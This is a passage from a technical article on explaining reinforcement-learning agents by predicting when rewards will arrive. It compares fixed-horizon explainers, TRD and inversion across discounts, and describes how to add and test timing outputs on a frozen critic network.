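Two starting states differed only in whether the taxi had 10 units of fuel or 9, and comparing them revealed the fuel level at which the policy switches to refuelling first. With 10 units, the explainers predicted a pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off soon after step 9, usually without refuelling. With 9, they predicted that the taxi would refuel and then pick up the passenger at about step 18 or later.

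In another state, the policy chose to drive south even though this gave it a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. The alternative, driving east, led to refuelling first but took longer and carried a similar risk of running out at some point.

Because the game is small, Ruggeri and colleagues could calculate the true probabilities and compare them with the predictions. The table shows the errors in percentage points, averaged over ten training runs. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

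| Event | Typical error, chosen actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop-off | 1.4 | 12 | 44 |
| Pickup | 1.0 | 18 | 21 |
| Refuelling | 0.7 | 23 | 21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.2 | 17 | 34 |
| Traffic | 1.6 | 28 | 48 |
| Move | 2.2 | 28 | 78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. They are reliable on average, though typical errors are low partly because most events are very unlikely at most steps. The largest errors could mislead someone about a particular decision. An error of 17 percentage points in the chance of running out of fuel changes the expected reward by 17, almost as much as a drop-off is worth. The largest errors were mostly for actions the policy didn't choose, and an analyst needs those predictions to explain why the policy preferred a different action. The explainers mostly underestimated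 probabilities, because all their predictions started at zero and the longer horizons learn from the shorter ones.

The explainers learn totals over fixed horizons and subtract them afterwards. Ruggeri and colleagues say this is necessary because learning the events at each delay directly would require complete runs of the policy. But the shifted targets in TRD need only one recorded transition and the action the policy would take next, so TRD could learn from the same exploratory data without subtraction.

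### Cost, accuracy and the agent being explained

The two states that were hard to tell apart earlier should have undiscounted predictions of 1 and 0 at step 30, so an error of 0.1 in these outputs would do little harm. In contrast, their ordinary values differ by at most 0.031 at any discount. Direct prediction is therefore better whenever an analyst can train new outputs. Inversion is mainly useful when critics at many discounts already exist and a blurred timeline is good enough.

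| Method | Outputs for a 100-step timeline | Main source of error | Policy it describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverting values across discounts | One per discount; more give a finer timeline | Magnified noise, or blurring from regularization | The one all the critics evaluate |
| TRD | 101 per action, or 11 with groups of ten | Slow learning at long delays | The retrained agent's |
| Fixed-horizon explainers | 100 per action and event | Slow learning at long delays, and subtraction | The original agent's |

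In the Atari tests, TRD explained the retrained agents, which scored 3% to 13% higher than the originals. Some of that difference may be chance, but the two sets of agents probably didn't play exactly alike. This doesn't matter if an engineer plans to deploy the retrained agent. But if the aim is to find out why the original agent made a mistake, the retrained agent might not make the same mistake, or might make it for another reason.

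Separate explainers keep the policy unchanged, but they don't show what the original critic learned. They predict what will happen under the policy, based on their own training data. If the critic wrongly predicts a large reward, a good explainer won't predict it.

### Adding outputs to a finished critic

A trained critic with a single discount gives only one equation relating its value estimate to the rewards expected at all future times, so no calculation on its output can recover when each reward is expected. But an analyst can train new outputs on the network's existing features, as Sherstan and colleagues did for new discounts.

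The analyst records activations and rewards as before, with the network frozen and the policy just as random, then trains the new outputs to predict the rewards at each delay, or in groups of delays, from the recorded activations. If the runs are long enough, the target for delay k is the reward k steps later, so no bootstrapping is needed. Targets that fall after an episode's true end are zero, but the analyst should leave out targets that are missing because a time limit cut the run short.

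With shorter recordings, the outputs can use shifted or fixed-horizon targets instead. Freezing the shared layers makes this safer because each output then has its own weights on fixed features, which is the case that De Asis and colleagues' stability argument covers.

To test the outputs, the analyst should keep some whole episodes out of training, because neighbouring steps of one episode are too similar for an independent test. In these episodes, rewards should arrive about 30% of the time when the prediction is 0.3. The outputs should also beat a baseline that predicts the average reward at each delay, regardless of state. If they don't, the features may contain no usable information about timing.

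A critic can lose information about when rewards will arrive without becoming less accurate. At γ = 0.99, a state 5 steps before a reward of 1 and a state 234 steps before a reward of 10 both have a value of about 0.95. The two values stay nearly equal as the agent approaches the first reward, so training doesn't force the critic's last layer to represent these states differently. If the timing can't be recovered from that layer, an analyst can try an earlier one or train a separate network to predict the timing from observations. If the separate network succeeds, the timing is predictable from the observations, but the critic's features may not contain it.

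The new outputs also make it possible to check the original critic. The earlier state has a reward of 1 after 5 steps and a reward of 10 after 200 steps, so an accurate timeline adds up to 2.29 with the discount of 0.99. If the critic outputs 3.0 in reward units and the observed rewards match the timeline, the critic overestimates the state's value by 0.71. This excess has no delay because it doesn't correspond to any reward that the policy collects.

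These recordings cover only the actions that the policy takes. To compare actions, the analyst can occasionally force a different first action and let the policy continue from there. If the simulator can return to a saved state, the analyst can also run the policy from that state many times and average the rewards at each delay, without training any outputs. If a reward of 1 arrives at a given step half the time, the average reward at that step over 400 runs has a standard error of 0.025.
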